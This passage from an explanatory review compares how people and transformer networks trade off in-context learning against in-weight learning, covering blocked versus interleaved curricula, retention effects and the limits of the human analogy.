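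People learned the rule-like task better from blocked examples and the rotated task better from interleaved ones. The differences were 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations, respectively. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner given the better order would beat about 68% of those given the worse order in the rule-like task, and about 63% in the rotated task. Psychologists have often explained such opposite effects by proposing two learning systems, one that finds rules and one that learns gradually from experience.

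Russin and colleagues show that one transformer can produce both effects. They first trained a network from random weights on a single task. Whether the task was rule-like or rotated, the network did better with interleaved examples than with blocked ones. With blocked examples, it learned category A and then forgot it during the block of B. Every answer in that block is B, so gradient updates can lower the loss by making B more likely for any stimulus.

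The networks that learned one-feature categories from context had been trained on 12,000 tasks, all rule-like, with blocked examples. With their weights frozen, they did better on new rule-like tasks when the examples were blocked, and they did poorly on the rotated task.

Finally, Russin and colleagues updated the weights of such a network while it also had the examples in its context. In the rule-like task, the network could already get the right answers from its context, so its errors were small and its weights barely changed. In the rotated task, its mistakes led to larger updates and to forgetting when the examples were blocked. The network therefore did better with blocked examples when it could rely on its context, and better with interleaved ones when it had to rely on its weights.

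The loss function explains the balance between memory and context, because it makes a model learn little in its weights from an example that the context has already made easy. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's score has size 1 − p. When the context raises p to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. When the context doesn't help and p is 0.5, the gradient is 0.5, which is 50 times as large.

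The same account covers the task with 25 coloured animals on a grid. People saw the nine animals in one full row and one full column. When the row and column came one after the other, 47 of 58 people could place the other 16 animals, compared with 36 of 60 when the nine were shuffled. Networks trained on such tasks also did better with the unshuffled order when they learned in context. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) describes two further orders from the human experiment. In one, people learned the middle row and the middle column in turn, and in the other they learned the two diagonals. The networks reproduced the human results for these orders too.

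In a version of the task with a rotated grid, the networks did better with interleaved examples. The original experiment did not test people on this version, so the networks' result is a prediction about how people would do.

The blocking advantage is less impressive, because the networks had practised only on blocked tasks, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that this practice caused it. Their experiments show how one network can have both advantages, but not why people learn rules better from blocked examples. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 provide more independent evidence, because they had no special training on the task. They placed new animals more accurately when the nine examples in the prompt were blocked, and the researchers suggest this may be because human writing often presents related examples together. Both models did poorly on the rotated grid, but they are several generations old,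 and current models may do much better.

### Flexibility and retention

If success in context leads to smaller weight updates, the network should also retain less of the examples once the context is gone. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking the network's attention to examples in its context. With more blocking, the network generalised less well from a few examples, learned more slowly and made more errors. But the errors produced larger weight updates, and the network later recalled the training examples better without context.

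People show a similar trade-off. When they have only a few associations to learn, they can hold them in working memory and quickly reach near-perfect performance. With more associations, they learn more slowly but remember them better afterwards. Prediction error, the gap between the reward a person expects and the one that arrives, may explain this. In recordings of brain activity, prediction-error signals are weaker when working memory can handle the task, and weaker signals go with worse memory later.

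The same trade-off may be why augmented fine-tuning data worked better when Lampinen and colleagues split it into single sentences. A developer who wants a model to store information in its weights should therefore avoid training examples whose context already contains the answer.

### How far the human analogy goes

Similar behaviour does not show that people and transformers use the same mechanism. Any learner that adopts whichever strategy works would switch from rules to memory as one image came to dominate the training trials. The brain also has more in common with recurrent networks than with transformers, as Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield point out. However, the recurrent networks they tested did not learn the "+3 steps" task from context.

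To look for closer parallels, they tracked how 40 people searched a blurred screen by moving the mouse to reveal a small area at a time. After uniform training, people's paths reached the matching image in 84.5% of context trials and the correct digit in 82.8%. After training at α = 2, the figures were 43.0% and 32.6%. People searched for the matching image first and then looked up only its digit. The transformer also used two steps, but in a different order. Its first attention head linked every image to the digit three positions ahead, and its second found the digit linked to the query.

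The mouse paths confirm that people used the rule, but they cannot show how the brain finds the match, because anyone who applies the rule has to look at those two places. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers share an algorithm.

The term "in-weights learning" is also less precise for people. A transformer's weights are fixed during the test, so an answer that isn't in the context must come from the weights. For people, the researchers could only remove the feedback and the matching image. A person who knows that the cat is 4 may have stored this through lasting changes in the brain, or may have kept it in mind for a few minutes. Russin and colleagues treat working memory as the human counterpart of in-context learning. On their view, a participant who remembers one or two digits from the most skewed condition could be learning in context,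 although the "+3 steps" study counts the same answer as in-weights learning.

The analogy also links context with rules and weights with memory, which is the reverse of the partial exposure test, where small transformers followed rules from their weights and compared examples in context. The tests measure different things. The memory test only requires recall of digits from training, so it cannot show how a person or a network would generalise from them. The networks that learned rules from context had already been trained on thousands of rule-like tasks. So neither human study shows that people have the same difference in inductive bias as the small transformers.

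The curriculum result for transformers does not match the one for people, but the amount of training also differed. People had 60 trials of each kind, while the transformers in the main experiment trained on 640,000 sequences, which gave later updates far more opportunity to overwrite earlier learning. The brain may also protect older memories in ways that a small transformer cannot, as the theory of complementary learning systems proposes.

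Transformers can benefit from other curricula. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, including Summerfield, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026). The network had to infer which symbol to copy from four examples in its context. When one task started at 90% of the training data and gradually fell to 50%, the network learned to generalise in all 100 training runs. When the two tasks were equally common throughout, it did so in only 22 of 100 runs, and in most of the others it appeared to memorise the training sequences.

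This is consistent with the failure on the "+3 steps" task, because the two curricula differed. The successful curriculum changed gradually and never removed either kind of example, and both of its tasks required the context. The "+3 steps" curriculum switched abruptly from trials that favoured one strategy to trials that favoured the other. Researchers could test how much the abrupt switch matters by giving people and transformers a gradual version of the "+3 steps" task.
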